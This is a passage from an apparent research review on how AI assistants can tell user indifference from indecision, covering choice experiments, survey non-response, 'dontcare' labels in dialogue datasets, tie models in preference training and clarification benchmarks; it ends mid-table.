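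Gerasimou (2021) points out in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* that a person who always accepts two options together could be indifferent between them or unable to compare them, and that both explanations predict the same choices. Regularity excludes the second explanation by assumption. The observer cannot test this assumption against the data because it places no further restriction on the choices, according to *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016). Choice data of this kind can therefore refute indifference but cannot establish it.

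Michael Mandler's "Indifference and Incompleteness Distinguished by Rational Trade" (2009) looks instead at series of exchanges. Someone who is indifferent between two things can swap them back and forth without harm, but an undecided person can lose through a series of swaps that each seem acceptable to her. She might trade rows plus £1 for the table, then the table for rows alone, and end up with her original layout but a pound poorer. If she is sensible, she will refuse some swaps that an indifferent person could accept freely. An observer can tell indifference from indecision this way only by following the whole series and assuming that she is guarding against such losses.

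Gerasimou's own solution is to let people decline to choose. In this model, a person chooses an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise defers the decision. She will therefore choose either of two options she finds equally good, but defer when faced with two she can't compare. Telling indifference from indecision this way no longer depends on regularity, but it does depend on people deferring only because they are undecided.

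### Paying to put a decision off

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, turned the small-improvement test into an experiment. Participants could commit now to a lottery, commit now to a sum of money, or keep both options open and decide a week later. Committing came with a small bonus. An indifferent person has no reason to give up the bonus, so anyone who preferred waiting to either commitment with its bonus counted as undecided. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete". But people may also wait because they value flexibility for its own sake or expect their tastes to change during the week.

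In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) used real headsets. They showed students all 26 menus of two to five headsets that can be made from five models. One group had to choose from every menu. The other could answer "I'm not choosing now", which cost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Changing an earlier choice cost several pounds. At the end, one menu counted for each participant, and a quarter of participants won the headset they finally chose from it.

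Of the 154 people who were free to defer, 35% did so at least once. Those people deferred on almost half of the menus, but the rate across the whole group was about one menu in six. In the first experiment, participants could try the headsets on before their final choice, so deferring might have been a way to get more information. In the second, participants learned nothing new by waiting, and the deferral rate was about the same.

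Forcing people to choose also made their choices less consistent. Participants contradicted themselves if, for example, they chose headset A over B from one menu and B over A from another. Among those who had to choose, 57% never contradicted themselves, compared with 71% of those who could defer. The gap came from people who described themselves as indecisive in a questionnaire. When forced to choose, only 47% of them were fully consistent, compared with 70% of the decisive participants. This difference disappeared when participants could defer. This suggests that an undecided user's forced answer is a poor guide to what she will want next time.

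Deferral is still a noisy sign of indecision, because some people defer even when they have only one option to consider. In the first experiment, some menus contained a single headset, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues left 58 people out of their main analysis because they had deferred on such menus.

Gerasimou's experiment is the only one of these that lets people express indifference and indecision separately. Its 273 participants saw 50 menus of gift-card pairs, each worth £20, and could tick as many pairs as they liked. Participants who ticked every pair would receive one at random, which is harmless to an indifferent person but risky for anyone with a favourite. About half of the participants could also defer their choice for 30p.

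In the latest version of the analysis, Gerasimou reports that about 55% of participants came close to following one of three models of stable preferences. A model with complete preferences fit best for 33% of participants, and one with gaps fit best for 22%. An earlier version found that nearly 80% of the participants whose choices were well explained by a model were indifferent between at least two pairs, and that nearly two thirds of those with gaps showed distinct patterns of indifference and indecision. Indifference and indecision are thus both common, and the same person can be indifferent between some options and undecided about others. The exact shares are less informative, because Gerasimou picked cards that every student in the town was likely to want, which makes indifference more likely.

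### Leaving a decision to chance

An undecided person might also hand the decision to a coin. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, had participants bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns, for a €15 prize. Urn B held red and black balls in unknown proportions. Urn A had a known mix, and its chance of winning started at 100% in the first of 21 decisions and fell by five percentage points each time. Participants could choose either urn or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a random device decided.

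Urn A's chance changes in steps of five percentage points, so the questions already include a series of small improvements. Someone who is truly indifferent when Urn A gives a 45% chance should prefer Urn A at 50% and Urn B when Urn A falls to 40%, so she should tick the middle option at most once. Of the 35 people in the main analysis, 48% ticked it at least twice.

Cettolin and Riedl then replaced the unknown urn with a guaranteed €7.50. Of 40 participants, 90% ticked the middle option no more than once, so carelessness or an inability to notice a five-point difference can hardly explain the first result. In a third experiment, Cettolin and Riedl raised the prize on Urn B to €20, and about 60% of 38 participants ticked the middle option repeatedly. These participants also ticked it at higher winning chances for Urn A, as one would expect if they had a range of guesses about Urn B instead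 of a single one.

The samples are small, and the analysis of the first experiment excludes about a third of the participants for taking plainly worse bets, though including them did not change the pattern. The result is still informative because of how the middle option was worded. Almost half of these people said they were indifferent across a range of bets that they could not all have found equal. Saying so was their only way to avoid choosing, as it is for a user who can answer only "A", "B" or "either".

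Some people may like leaving choices to chance. The published version of *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) added an experiment in which delegating could cost a small amount. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, half of those who delegated repeatedly were never willing to pay for it, which fits indecision, and about a third always paid, which fits a taste for randomising.

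Other work gives more reason to be careful with this evidence. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, had 900 online participants divide a choice between two lotteries, say 70% on one and 30% on the other, and then divide a second choice between one of those lotteries and the mixture they had just made. People who wanted the mixture for its own sake should have put nearly everything on it, but less than 15% of the observations fitted this. About 75% to 80% of the mixtures fitted another explanation, in which people prefer one lottery but express the preference with some noise. Participants could also skip the task and take an undisclosed substitute, which Adeney treated as a sign of an uncertain preference. They did this 10% to 15% of the time. Adeney also cites an experiment by Rehbeck and Stelnicki in which people mixed two sums of money. More than 70% of the mixtures gave some chance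 to the smaller sum, although presumably nobody was undecided about whether they wanted more money.

In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) try to isolate indecision by looking for choices that are inconsistent with every reasonable model of complete preferences. Their participants bet on which of two shapes was larger, could split the bet, and could state a range of odds for each shape instead of a single figure. Many choices fitted standard theory, but a good part of the rest were inconsistent with complete preferences even under very weak assumptions. Participants also took longer when they gave a range, which suggests that they were thinking and not clicking at random. All of them wanted to win, so their uncertainty was about a fact, the size of a shape.

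The headset, urn and shape experiments measure indecision in different ways, but there is little disagreement in their results that it exists. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) let people say directly that they could not rank two gambles, and about 40% did so, though not often. I would not apply any of these percentages to requests made to an assistant, where the options are less artificial and users can usually change their minds without penalty.

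### "No opinion" and the middle of the scale

Survey researchers face the same problem, because people tend to answer questions even when they have no opinion. In "Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs" (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist. About a third gave an opinion when the interviewer did not offer the option of having none. A user whom an assistant asks about lug depth may likewise answer without having a preference.

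Offering a "no opinion" option creates a different error. Jon Krosnick and colleagues (2002) compared survey questions with and without it. People chose the option more often if they had less education or were further into a long questionnaire, and offering it did not make the remaining answers more reliable. The researchers concluded that many respondents who chose it had a view, or could have formed one, and chose it to save effort.

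The middle answer on a survey scale is also ambiguous. Patrick Sturgis, Caroline Roberts and Patten Smith (2014) went back to respondents who had answered "neither agree nor disagree" and asked what they meant. Most turned out to have no opinion on the issue rather than a neutral one. Ties in people's ratings of AI answers are similarly ambiguous.

In 1972, Kalman Kaplan proposed a partial remedy, asking about the good and bad sides separately. On a single scale from negative to positive, someone with strong feelings both ways lands in the middle, as does someone with no feelings at all. On two scales, the first person scores high on both and the second scores low on both. The office worker could say how much she would like rows and how much she would like a table, but even that might not help if she would like any layout. Asking "Would it bother you if I chose?" comes closer to what the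 assistant needs to know, though it still relies on her having thought about the chairs.

### When silence means "I don't mind"

Usually the assistant has only the request. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in "Logic and Conversation" (1975) that listeners routinely draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. They assume that the speaker is cooperating, and so gives as much information as the conversation requires and no more. If the office worker asks for a room on Tuesday and doesn't mention a floor, a listener would naturally conclude that any floor will do, because she would have named one if she had a preference.

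How far this holds depends on how likely she would have been to mention the detail if she cared. Suppose half of all users care about a detail, and those who don't care never mention it. If 90% of those who care would speak up, only about 9% of the silent users care. If only 20% would speak up, about 44% of the silent users care. In the earlier example, where the burden of a question is a twentieth of what is at stake, asking is worthwhile when the chance that the user cares is above 10%. The assistant should therefore go ahead in the first case and ask in the second, even though the request is the same.

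People who care stay silent for several reasons. The office worker may think the detail too obvious to state, as with six seats for six people, and by Grice's own principle she shouldn't labour it. She may wrongly suppose that the assistant knows about her colleague's video call. She may not have made up her mind about the chairs. Or she may not know that the rooms differ. If she doesn't know that the fourth-floor rooms have no screens, her silence about floors is no evidence that she doesn't mind which floor she gets.

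That last case is common in shopping. Saracay and colleagues note that a novice may not realise that hiking boots come in narrow and wide fittings, so she cannot mention width even if it will matter a lot on a long walk. Her silence is stronger evidence of indifference if she has scrolled past a list of widths, because she has at least had the chance to object.

### Helping users form a preference

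Saracay and colleagues argue that assistants should help with this, not only collect preferences that users already have. The earlier distinction between features that need only a question, those that need examples and those that need an explanation comes from the economics of information, where they are known as *search*, *experience* and *credence* features. In clothing, the difference between viscose and lyocell is a credence feature.

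In a test of the idea, 25 people imagined buying a sweater. For each of ten features, they could answer a question about it, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. None answered all ten questions directly. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same class for everyone, so an assistant can't work from a fixed list of things that need explaining.

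The study shows that help leads participants to state preferences, but they may not hold the preferences they state. Saracay and colleagues counted any stated preference as a success, yet Bishop's respondents stated preferences about a law that did not exist. The three available responses also did not include "I don't mind", so a participant who was indifferent to necklines had to answer anyway or ask for help she did not need.

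The same paper introduces CoShop, a test in which an AI shopping agent talks to a simulated user for up to five turns and then recommends five items, from which the user selects one. Each of the three catalogues (clothes, films and books) has 100 users. Each user has a target, the last item that a real customer bought or rated highly, and the agent succeeds if the user selects it. In the clothing catalogue, the user starts out aware of about four preferences out of 37, on average. The agent can make the user aware of others only by giving the right kind of help.

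Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to learn them through conversation. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 57.0% of cases when questions alone could bring out every preference, and in 27.7% when some preferences needed examples or explanations. Newer models have since replaced both. The five models in the test typically asked between six and ten questions per conversation, and none volunteered explanations of technical features. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm something users had already said. Access to the user's past ratings did not significantly help the two models that received it, but fuller descriptions of the example items raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate from 36% to 46%.

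Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users are easier to help than real ones. One example or explanation is enough for a simulated user to form a preference, which then never changes. They also used a program to identify which feature an agent was asking about, and it was right only 74% of the time.

CoShop has a larger gap for telling indifference from ignorance, because its simulated users care about every feature of the target. If a real customer bought a sweater without a hood, the simulated customer wants no hood, although the real one may never have thought about hoods. The rule for sorting features makes this worse. When a customer buys items with some feature about as often as it occurs in the catalogue, the rule classes it as an experience feature, meaning that she needs to see examples before she knows what she wants. But a customer who didn't care about the feature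 would buy it at about the same rate. CoShop therefore rewards an agent for drawing out preferences on details where the purchase record is equally consistent with indifference.

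## Labelled data: where "don't care" is recorded and where it is lost

A purchase record shows what a customer bought, but not which features she cared about. The designers of older booking systems recorded preferences better, using one label for a user who had no preference and another for a subject that had not come up. Chat models learn largely from comparisons between two responses, and most collections of comparisons have no label for a rater who has no preference.

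### Two labels for a missing value

Restaurant-booking systems of the 2010s worked from a fixed form. Each field, such as area, food or price range, was called a *slot*, and the running record of what the caller wanted was called the *dialogue state*. *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge* (Henderson, Thomson and Williams, 2014) describes a contest between programs that keep this record. The contest's restaurant guide had five areas, 91 kinds of food and three price ranges. A slot could also hold "dontcare", which meant that the user had no preference, or "none", which meant that the user had not yet given a valid value.

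"Dontcare" therefore records indifference, but only once the user has expressed it. In the meeting room example, the floor, equipment, seats and layout would all start as "none", although the office worker is indifferent only to the floor. If the assistant asked about the floor and she said "either", that slot would change to "dontcare". If she had not made up her mind about the layout and answered "whatever", that slot would change to "dontcare" too.

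Henderson and colleagues also prepared a set of labels based on what the caller says later. The standard labels keep a slot at "none" until the caller gives a value, whereas these give each turn the next value the caller will settle on, so the food slot can hold "Chinese" or "dontcare" before she has mentioned food. To score well on them, a program has to predict whether a caller who hasn't mentioned food will turn out to have a preference. The programs gave a probability for each value, so their probability for "dontcare" is close to what an assistant needs to decide whether to ask. However, all nine of the contest's headline scores used the standard labels, which reward a program for tracking what the caller has already said.

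The callers were paid workers with assigned tasks, so if a task named no area, the caller had no stake in the answer. The calls are good examples of how people say they don't mind, but they can't show how often real diners don't mind.

MultiWOZ, which Budzianowski and colleagues released in 2018, uses the same labels for more than 10,000 written conversations about hotels, trains, taxis and other services. One worker played a user with an assigned goal, while another played the assistant, searched a database and filled in the dialogue state during the conversation.

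### TRADE's slot gate

*Transferable Multi-Domain State Generator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (Wu, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADE, a neural network that fills in 30 of MultiWOZ's slots from the conversation. For each slot, TRADE combines the words of the recent conversation into a summary, giving more weight to words relevant to that slot. A component called the *slot gate* then classifies the summary as "ptr" (short for pointer, meaning that the user gave a value), "dontcare" or "none".

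The gate calculates a score s for each class and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(class) = e^s(class) / (e^s(ptr) + e^s(dontcare) + e^s(none)).

Scores of 0 for "ptr", 2 for "dontcare" and 1 for "none" give probabilities of about 9%, 67% and 24%. TRADE takes the most probable class, here "dontcare". Another component has meanwhile generated a value for the slot by copying words from the conversation or drawing on its own vocabulary, but TRADE keeps that value only if the class is "ptr". If a user types "I want a cheap restaurant, any area is fine", the gate should respond as follows.

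| Slot | What the user typed | Class | What TRADE stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range | "cheap" | ptr | cheap |
| Area | "any area is fine" | dontcare | does not care |
| Food | nothing | none | not mentioned |

During training, the penalty for each slot is the negative logarithm of the probability the gate gave to the annotator's label. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.41 if the annotator wrote "dontcare" and 1.41 if she wrote "none". An annotator who carelessly enters "none" after "any area is fine" therefore trains the gate to ignore the phrase.

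### How often annotators confused the labels

The original annotators wrote "none" where they should have written "dontcare" thousands of times. For *MultiWOZ 2.1* (Eric, Goel and colleagues, 2019), new annotators went through the conversations turn by turn, and their most frequent correction by far was from "none" to "dontcare". In one conversation, a user had typed "No particular price range", and the original annotator had left the price range at "none". *MultiWOZ 2.3* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2020) and *MultiWOZ 2.4* (Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz, 2021) corrected the data again.

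| Version | Conversations corrected | Changed to "dontcare" | Changed to "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | All | 6,279 (from "none") | 1,049 (from "dontcare") |
| 2.3 | All | 563 | 221 |
| 2.4 | 2,000 for validation and testing | 1,614 (from "none" or a value) | 2,846 (from "dontcare" or a value) |

These counts are not error rates. In version 2.4 they cover all 30 slots at every turn, so a mistake early in a conversation is counted again at each later turn. The last row also includes errors other than confusion between the two labels, such as values that annotators recorded but users never mentioned. Still, mistakes clearly ran in both directions. In one case that Ye and colleagues corrected, the user had typed only "I am planning a trip in Cambridge", but the annotator had recorded that she did not care whether her hotel had internet.

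Programs trained on these data made errors on the same distinction. One tracker that Eric and colleagues tested misread "dontcare" as "none" 331 times with the original labels and 748 times with the corrected ones. They suggest that the corrections made "dontcare" harder to learn. The corrected data also contain more "dontcare" labels, so there were more chances to make this error.

Han and colleagues measured what share of the slots in each class TRADE's gate recognised. With version 2.1, it found 99% of the "none" slots but only 33% of the "dontcare" slots, rising to 42% with version 2.3. A booking system that reads "dontcare" as "none" may ask the user again about something she has just said she doesn't mind. The usual accuracy figures hide this weakness because most slots are "none" at any given moment. In the original tests by Wu and colleagues, TRADE filled 97% of individual slots correctly.

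Some of the disputed cases have no clear answer. Ye and colleagues give the example of a user who types "the hotel does not need to have internet". She may want a hotel without internet, or she may not care whether it has internet. A user who asks for "a hotel with 4 stars" may want a hotel rather than a guesthouse, or may be using "hotel" to mean any place to stay.

The teams also disagreed about what it means when a user accepts a suggestion. Suppose the assistant recommends a museum in the centre, and the user likes it and asks for the phone number. Ye and colleagues leave the area at "none", because she never asked for the centre. Han and colleagues record the details of a single recommended place once the user accepts it, as if she had required them. A program that learns from such records will treat some indifferent users as having firm preferences.

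Trackers of this kind belong to the period before general chat models, but some developers still label indifference separately. Mahdipour Aghabagher and Momtazi (2025), in *Hybrid Dialogue State Tracking for Persian Chatbots*, combine older components with a GPT model. If a user asks for cinema times and answers "whatever" when asked which film, the system labels the answer "don't care" and chooses a film by default. If the reply is vague or off the subject, it asks the user to clarify. The system got every part of the dialogue state right 73% of the time, but this score combines five abilities, and Mahdipour Aghabagher and Momtazi do not report how often it recognised "whatever" correctly. They also treat "whatever" as indifference, although a user may say it because she hasn't decided or is tired of questions.

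### What a forced choice leaves out

The comparisons that train chat models usually contain less information, because a rater only marks the better of two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that she prefers response 1 depends only on the gap between the responses' scores, r₁ − r₂. For a single pair of responses, the gap that best fits the data is ln(n₁/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of raters who chose response 1 and response 2.

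Suppose 100 people compare a room on the second floor with an otherwise identical room on the fourth. None of them minds which they get, but the form requires a choice, and 50 click on each. Another 100 people compare a room with a screen and a room with a whiteboard. Half need the screen and half need the whiteboard, so they also split 50 to 50. The fitted gap between the two options' scores is ln(50/50) = 0 for both pairs, even though only asking about the equipment could help users. If an assistant picks the equipment without asking, 50 of the 100 people get a room without what they need, whereas picking the floor harms no one.

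Uneven splits have the same problem. Imagine a *relaxed* group of 100 raters in which 60 do not mind, 30 want response 1 and 10 want response 2. If the 60 choose at random, the expected count is 60 to 40. In a *divided* group of 100, 60 want response 1 and 40 want response 2. The gap is ln(60/40) = 0.41 for both groups, but giving everyone response 1 would disappoint 10 people in the relaxed group and 40 in the divided one.

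### What a tie option recovers

Statisticians dealt with ties long before chat models existed. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces the work back to Glenn and David in 1960. The two best-known extensions of the Bradley–Terry formula to ties are by Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970). *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning behind each.

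Rao and Kupper assumed that judges can't perceive very small differences, so a judge declares a tie whenever the difference she perceives is below a threshold. Write λ for e^r, the *strength* of a response, and ν for a number that sets how common ties are. Then

P(1 wins) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + νλ₂),

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)λ₁λ₂ / [(λ₁ + νλ₂)(λ₂ + νλ₁)].

When ν = 1, ties never happen and the first line is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

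Davidson wanted the odds between the two responses, among judges who choose one, to depend only on their strengths. He also wanted the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. This gives

P(1 wins) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + 2ν√(λ₁λ₂)),

P(tie) = 2ν√(λ₁λ₂) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + 2ν√(λ₁λ₂)),

and here ties disappear when ν = 0.

With a tie button, all 100 people who don't mind about the floor could press it, while the 100 who care about the equipment would still split 50 to 50. The answers would then separate the two cases completely, but the fitted gap would still be zero in both. Only ν would differ, taking its highest possible value for the floor and its lowest for the equipment.

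This matters because developers often set a single ν for all their data. Chen and colleagues assume that equally good responses tie half the time, which means ν = 3 in the Rao–Kupper model and ν = 1 in Davidson's. The table shows the results for the relaxed and divided groups when the statistician fixes ν this way and when they fit a separate ν for each group.

| | Relaxed group | Divided group |
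|---|---|---|
| Answers with a tie button | 30 for response 1, 10 for response 2, 60 ties | 60 for response 1, 40 for response 2, no ties |
| Bradley–Terry gap after a forced choice | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Davidson gap, separate ν | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| Davidson gap, ν = 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Rao–Kupper gap, separate ν | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Rao–Kupper gap, ν = 3 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| People disappointed if everyone gets response 1 | 10 | 40 |

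With a separate ν, both models give the relaxed group a larger gap, which makes sense because response 1 is the safer pick there. With a fixed ν, the Davidson gap depends only on the difference in wins between the two responses, which is 20 in both groups, so the distinction disappears again. The fixed Rao–Kupper model even gives the divided group the larger gap. A developer who collects ties and then trains a single score with a fixed ν can therefore lose much of what the ties recorded. Fitting ν separately for each pair of responses would take many raters per pair, but datasets with more than one rater typically have three to five.

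Tie models do help estimate the size of the gaps. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) assume that raters follow the Rao–Kupper model but have to choose, so they toss a coin whenever they would have declared a tie. They prove that the Bradley–Terry formula then underestimates every nonzero gap. With ν = 5, for instance, a true gap of 1 is estimated as 0.58.

Liu and colleagues used this result to correct the training of a small language model on HH-RLHF, a public collection of more than 160,000 human comparisons from Anthropic. The model then predicted 60% of test comparisons correctly, up from 53%. But the correction is zero wherever the gap is zero, so it cannot separate the floor from the equipment. It also assumes that raters who don't mind choose as if by coin toss. If they tend to click on the first response, their clicks look like a mild preference.

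In one near-tie from HH-RLHF, a user wants to buy a suit and does not know how to begin. One response asks about his price range and the other about his measurements. Liu and colleagues report an average gap of 0.0002 between the two responses across ten reward models. Raters may have found the questions equally useful, or may have disagreed about which should come first.

### Training chat models on ties

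Many developers discard ties. Chen and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 dropped pairs of similar quality and kept only those with a clearly better response. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common training method, the chat model learns directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Training widens the gap between two responses in favour of the preferred one, where the gap is the change in their relative probability since training began, multiplied by a constant.

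To find out what this loses, Chen and colleagues had a model translate each sentence of a Chinese text 32 times and scored the translations automatically. The best and worst translations of a sentence formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. They then tested how well models could tell new clear pairs from new tied pairs. A model trained with ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone recognised 87% of the clear pairs but only 33% of the ties. It gave most tied pairs a preference close to 0% or 100%, even though the two translations were almost equal in quality. A model trained on both kinds of pair, using the Rao–Kupper formula, recognised 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the ties.

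Adding the ties to ordinary DPO made translations and summaries worse. Using the Rao–Kupper or Davidson formula instead preserved quality and kept the model closer to its starting point. The experiment's weakness as evidence about indifference is that an automatic score defined the ties. Two translations can have the same score even if one is formal and the other chatty, and a reader might care a lot about that difference.

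Several methods from 2026 go further with ties. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) creates them deliberately, by taking a preferred response and changing only features that should not matter. Training on such a tie has an effect only if the model favours one version, so the method selects the ties that will correct the model most. The designers decide what users should be indifferent to. If they treated length as irrelevant, for example, they would train the model to ignore something that many users care about.

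*PLC-DPO* (2026) adds a "tie" state to a method for correcting doubtful labels. One of its stress tests replaces 5% to 30% of the training pairs with equally scored pairs whose winner is chosen at random. This imitates a rater who has no preference and picks at random, but equal scores are again only a proxy for indifference.

*Beyond Pairs* (2026) trains on whole rankings of responses. It puts tied responses and *incomparable* responses, which nobody can rank against each other, into the same class, and neither kind affects training. This is sensible if the aim is only to avoid learning a false preference. But it erases the difference between people who find two options equally good and people who can't rank them, which economists such as Gerasimou have measured.

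### When raters disagree

When several people rate the same pair, their disagreement is also evidence. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides this disagreement into noise, which comes from inattention, unclear instructions and other mistakes, and signal, which comes from differences in belief and experience. Researchers can reduce the noise by improving the task, but they should record and analyse the signal.

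Most disagreement between raters about chat responses seems to be informative rather than random. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of responses and could call it a tie or say whether their preference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as divided if raters favoured different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided.

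They then read a sample of the divided pairs to find out why. A pair could have more than one cause. Length was a cause in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and an underspecified request was a cause in 20% and 22%. Errors in a response were a cause in only 14% and 24%. In one underspecified request, the user asked the model to pretend to be a database server. One response described itself as a server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. A user who wanted to practise commands would have had no use for the description.

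Reward models trained on these data poorly separated pairs that divided raters from pairs they agreed on. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict the combined scores in HelpSteer2. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points when raters agreed on the better one and 0.86 when most of them saw a tie. When raters had significant preferences in opposite directions, the gap was 1.34, closer to agreement than to a tie. Training on every rater's answer instead of a combined label did not solve the problem.

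Zhang and colleagues' reward model gives each response an average score and a spread. They measured how often a model ranks a randomly chosen pair of responses that divided annotators as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair that annotators agreed on. Guessing would score 0.5, and their model scored 0.16 higher than standard reward models. Such a model needs information about the strength of preferences, which plain comparisons lack, as Fang and colleagues proved. The MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets both include some of this information.

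Tests in which a language model acts as the judge have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues found that such judges consistently pick a winner even when people disagree, and that they can mark an assistant down for asking a user to clarify an underspecified request.

### What a tie can mean

A tie button is still an imperfect record of indifference. People use it when they have one. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) reports ties in 14% to 18% of answers in a collection of 13,952 comparisons between arguments, depending on the aspect of quality. Language models that judged the same arguments sometimes chose ties far more often, and larger models chose them less. Liu and colleagues had two models look for ties in HH-RLHF. Llama found 847 and Qwen found 3,553, which suggests that the number of ties depends heavily on the judge.

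On arena websites, users put a question to two chat models and vote for the better answer or declare a draw. The usual ranking methods treat a draw as a sign that the models are equally able, but *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that the question's difficulty and subjectivity predict draws better than the closeness of the models' ratings does.

A rater may also press the button because she can't judge. Rao and Kupper originally explained ties this way, as coming from a judge whose "sense of perception is not sharp enough". Someone who can't read code may rate two programs as equal when one will crash. She would care about the difference if she could see it, so her tie doesn't show indifference. Other raters may not have noticed the feature in question. *Interpretable Feature Discovery* makes this point about its own data, where a missing answer reflects a lack of salience as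 much as similarity.

Finally, the rater is usually not the user. A rater who compares a booking with a screen and a booking with a whiteboard doesn't know that a colleague will join by video. She may reasonably call it a tie, and the office worker would still end up in the wrong room. When Liu and colleagues had language models compare responses, they let the models answer "both" or "neither" as well as name a winner, which separates two good responses from two bad ones. For deciding when to ask, it would be more useful to separate "either is fine" from "I can't judge" and from "it depends on something the request doesn't mention". An assistant should consider asking a question when raters give the last answer, but at present most raters can only call it a tie or pick at random.

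## Benchmarks: asking when it matters and holding back when it does not

Benchmarks give a system an incomplete request and record how it responds. This is a more direct test of whether the assistant should have asked something first, which a rater cannot show by comparing two finished answers.

Early benchmarks focused on the wording of the request. Sewon Min and colleagues built AmbigQA (2020) from questions people had typed into Google, and found more than one plausible answer to over half of them. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. Systems had to find the plausible answers and rewrite the question to fit each one. For ClariQ, released the same year, Mohammad Aliannejadi and colleagues collected search requests along with clarifying questions and replies, and labelled each request from 1 to 4 by how much it needed clarifying.

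Both benchmarks score whether a request is ambiguous, but not whether the ambiguity matters to the person who made it. A request gets the same label whether it comes from someone who has just watched the 2014 film and wants one particular name, or from someone who is idly curious and may be happy with any of the three.

### Recognising a gap without asking about it

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous, to compare how well they recognised ambiguity with how often they asked about it. In one test, the models had to label each question as ambiguous or unambiguous. In another, they had to answer the question, and a separate model checked whether the response included a clarifying question.

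GPT-4o labelled 80% of the ambiguous questions correctly, GPT-4 only 15%, and the other eight models between 55% and 76%. When the task was to answer the questions, no model asked for clarification on more than 5% of the ambiguous ones. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages, which might have revealed the other possible answers, made most models ask even less often.

Many models labelled clear questions as ambiguous, which suggests that they were worse at detecting ambiguity than Su and Cardie imply when they conclude that models often detect it but do not show it. GPT-4o labelled 62% of the clear questions as ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B applied the label to 70% of the ambiguous questions and 68% of the clear ones, so its labels barely distinguished the two. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so slightly more often for clear questions (5.4%) than for ambiguous ones (4.9%).

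The models were also instructed to answer directly, which explains the low rates of asking. The models date from 2023 to 2025, so they are well behind current ones.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, from October 2026, covers newer systems and longer tasks. It studies deep research agents, which search the web over many steps and then write a report with citations. To find out what people omit from their questions, three junior researchers used such an agent for two weeks and rewrote their questions whenever an answer disappointed them. In 176 cases, the final question included information missing from the original. The researchers added a limit on scope (such as a period or a population) in 45% of these cases, a technical term in 37% and a preference about the answer in 33%.

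The study then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions and gave the questions to three agents, without hinting that anything was missing. The table shows how the agents responded when all three kinds of detail were removed. Each range covers three benchmarks.

| Agent | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |
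| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |

GPT-5.4 was somewhat sensitive to how much was missing. When only a preference was missing, it asked in about 2% of cases or fewer. A missing preference generally harmed the reports less than a missing technical term or scope limit, so asking less often in those cases was reasonable.

An "unaware" agent may still have filled the gap correctly if the missing detail was guessable. One question was about how methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe eczema. With "moderate-to-severe" removed, DR Tulu still covered severe cases and kept a perfect score. Another was about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy, and here the missing detail, the operation, was not guessable. Without it, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

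Surprisingly, in three of four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that did not mention the gap. This may be because, as the study suggests, agents tended to state assumptions where the gap was hard to fill and a question would have served the user better.

### The shared-action rule

To find out whether a system asks at the right times, a benchmark also needs tasks where something is missing but a question would not help. Li and colleagues built theirs from matched pairs, using their rule that an assistant should act whenever some option is acceptable under every preference consistent with what it knows. In symbols, it should act if

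A(p₁) ∩ A(p₂) ∩ … ≠ ∅,

where A(p) is the set of acceptable options for a user with preference p. If every possible preference can be satisfied but no single option satisfies them all, it asks.

In one of their examples, four residents are choosing one of four apartments. They have agreed to look at the worst rank each apartment gets from any resident and take the apartment where that rank is best. The numbers are ranks, with 1 for a resident's favourite.

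| | Apartment 1 | Apartment 2 | Apartment 3 | Apartment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
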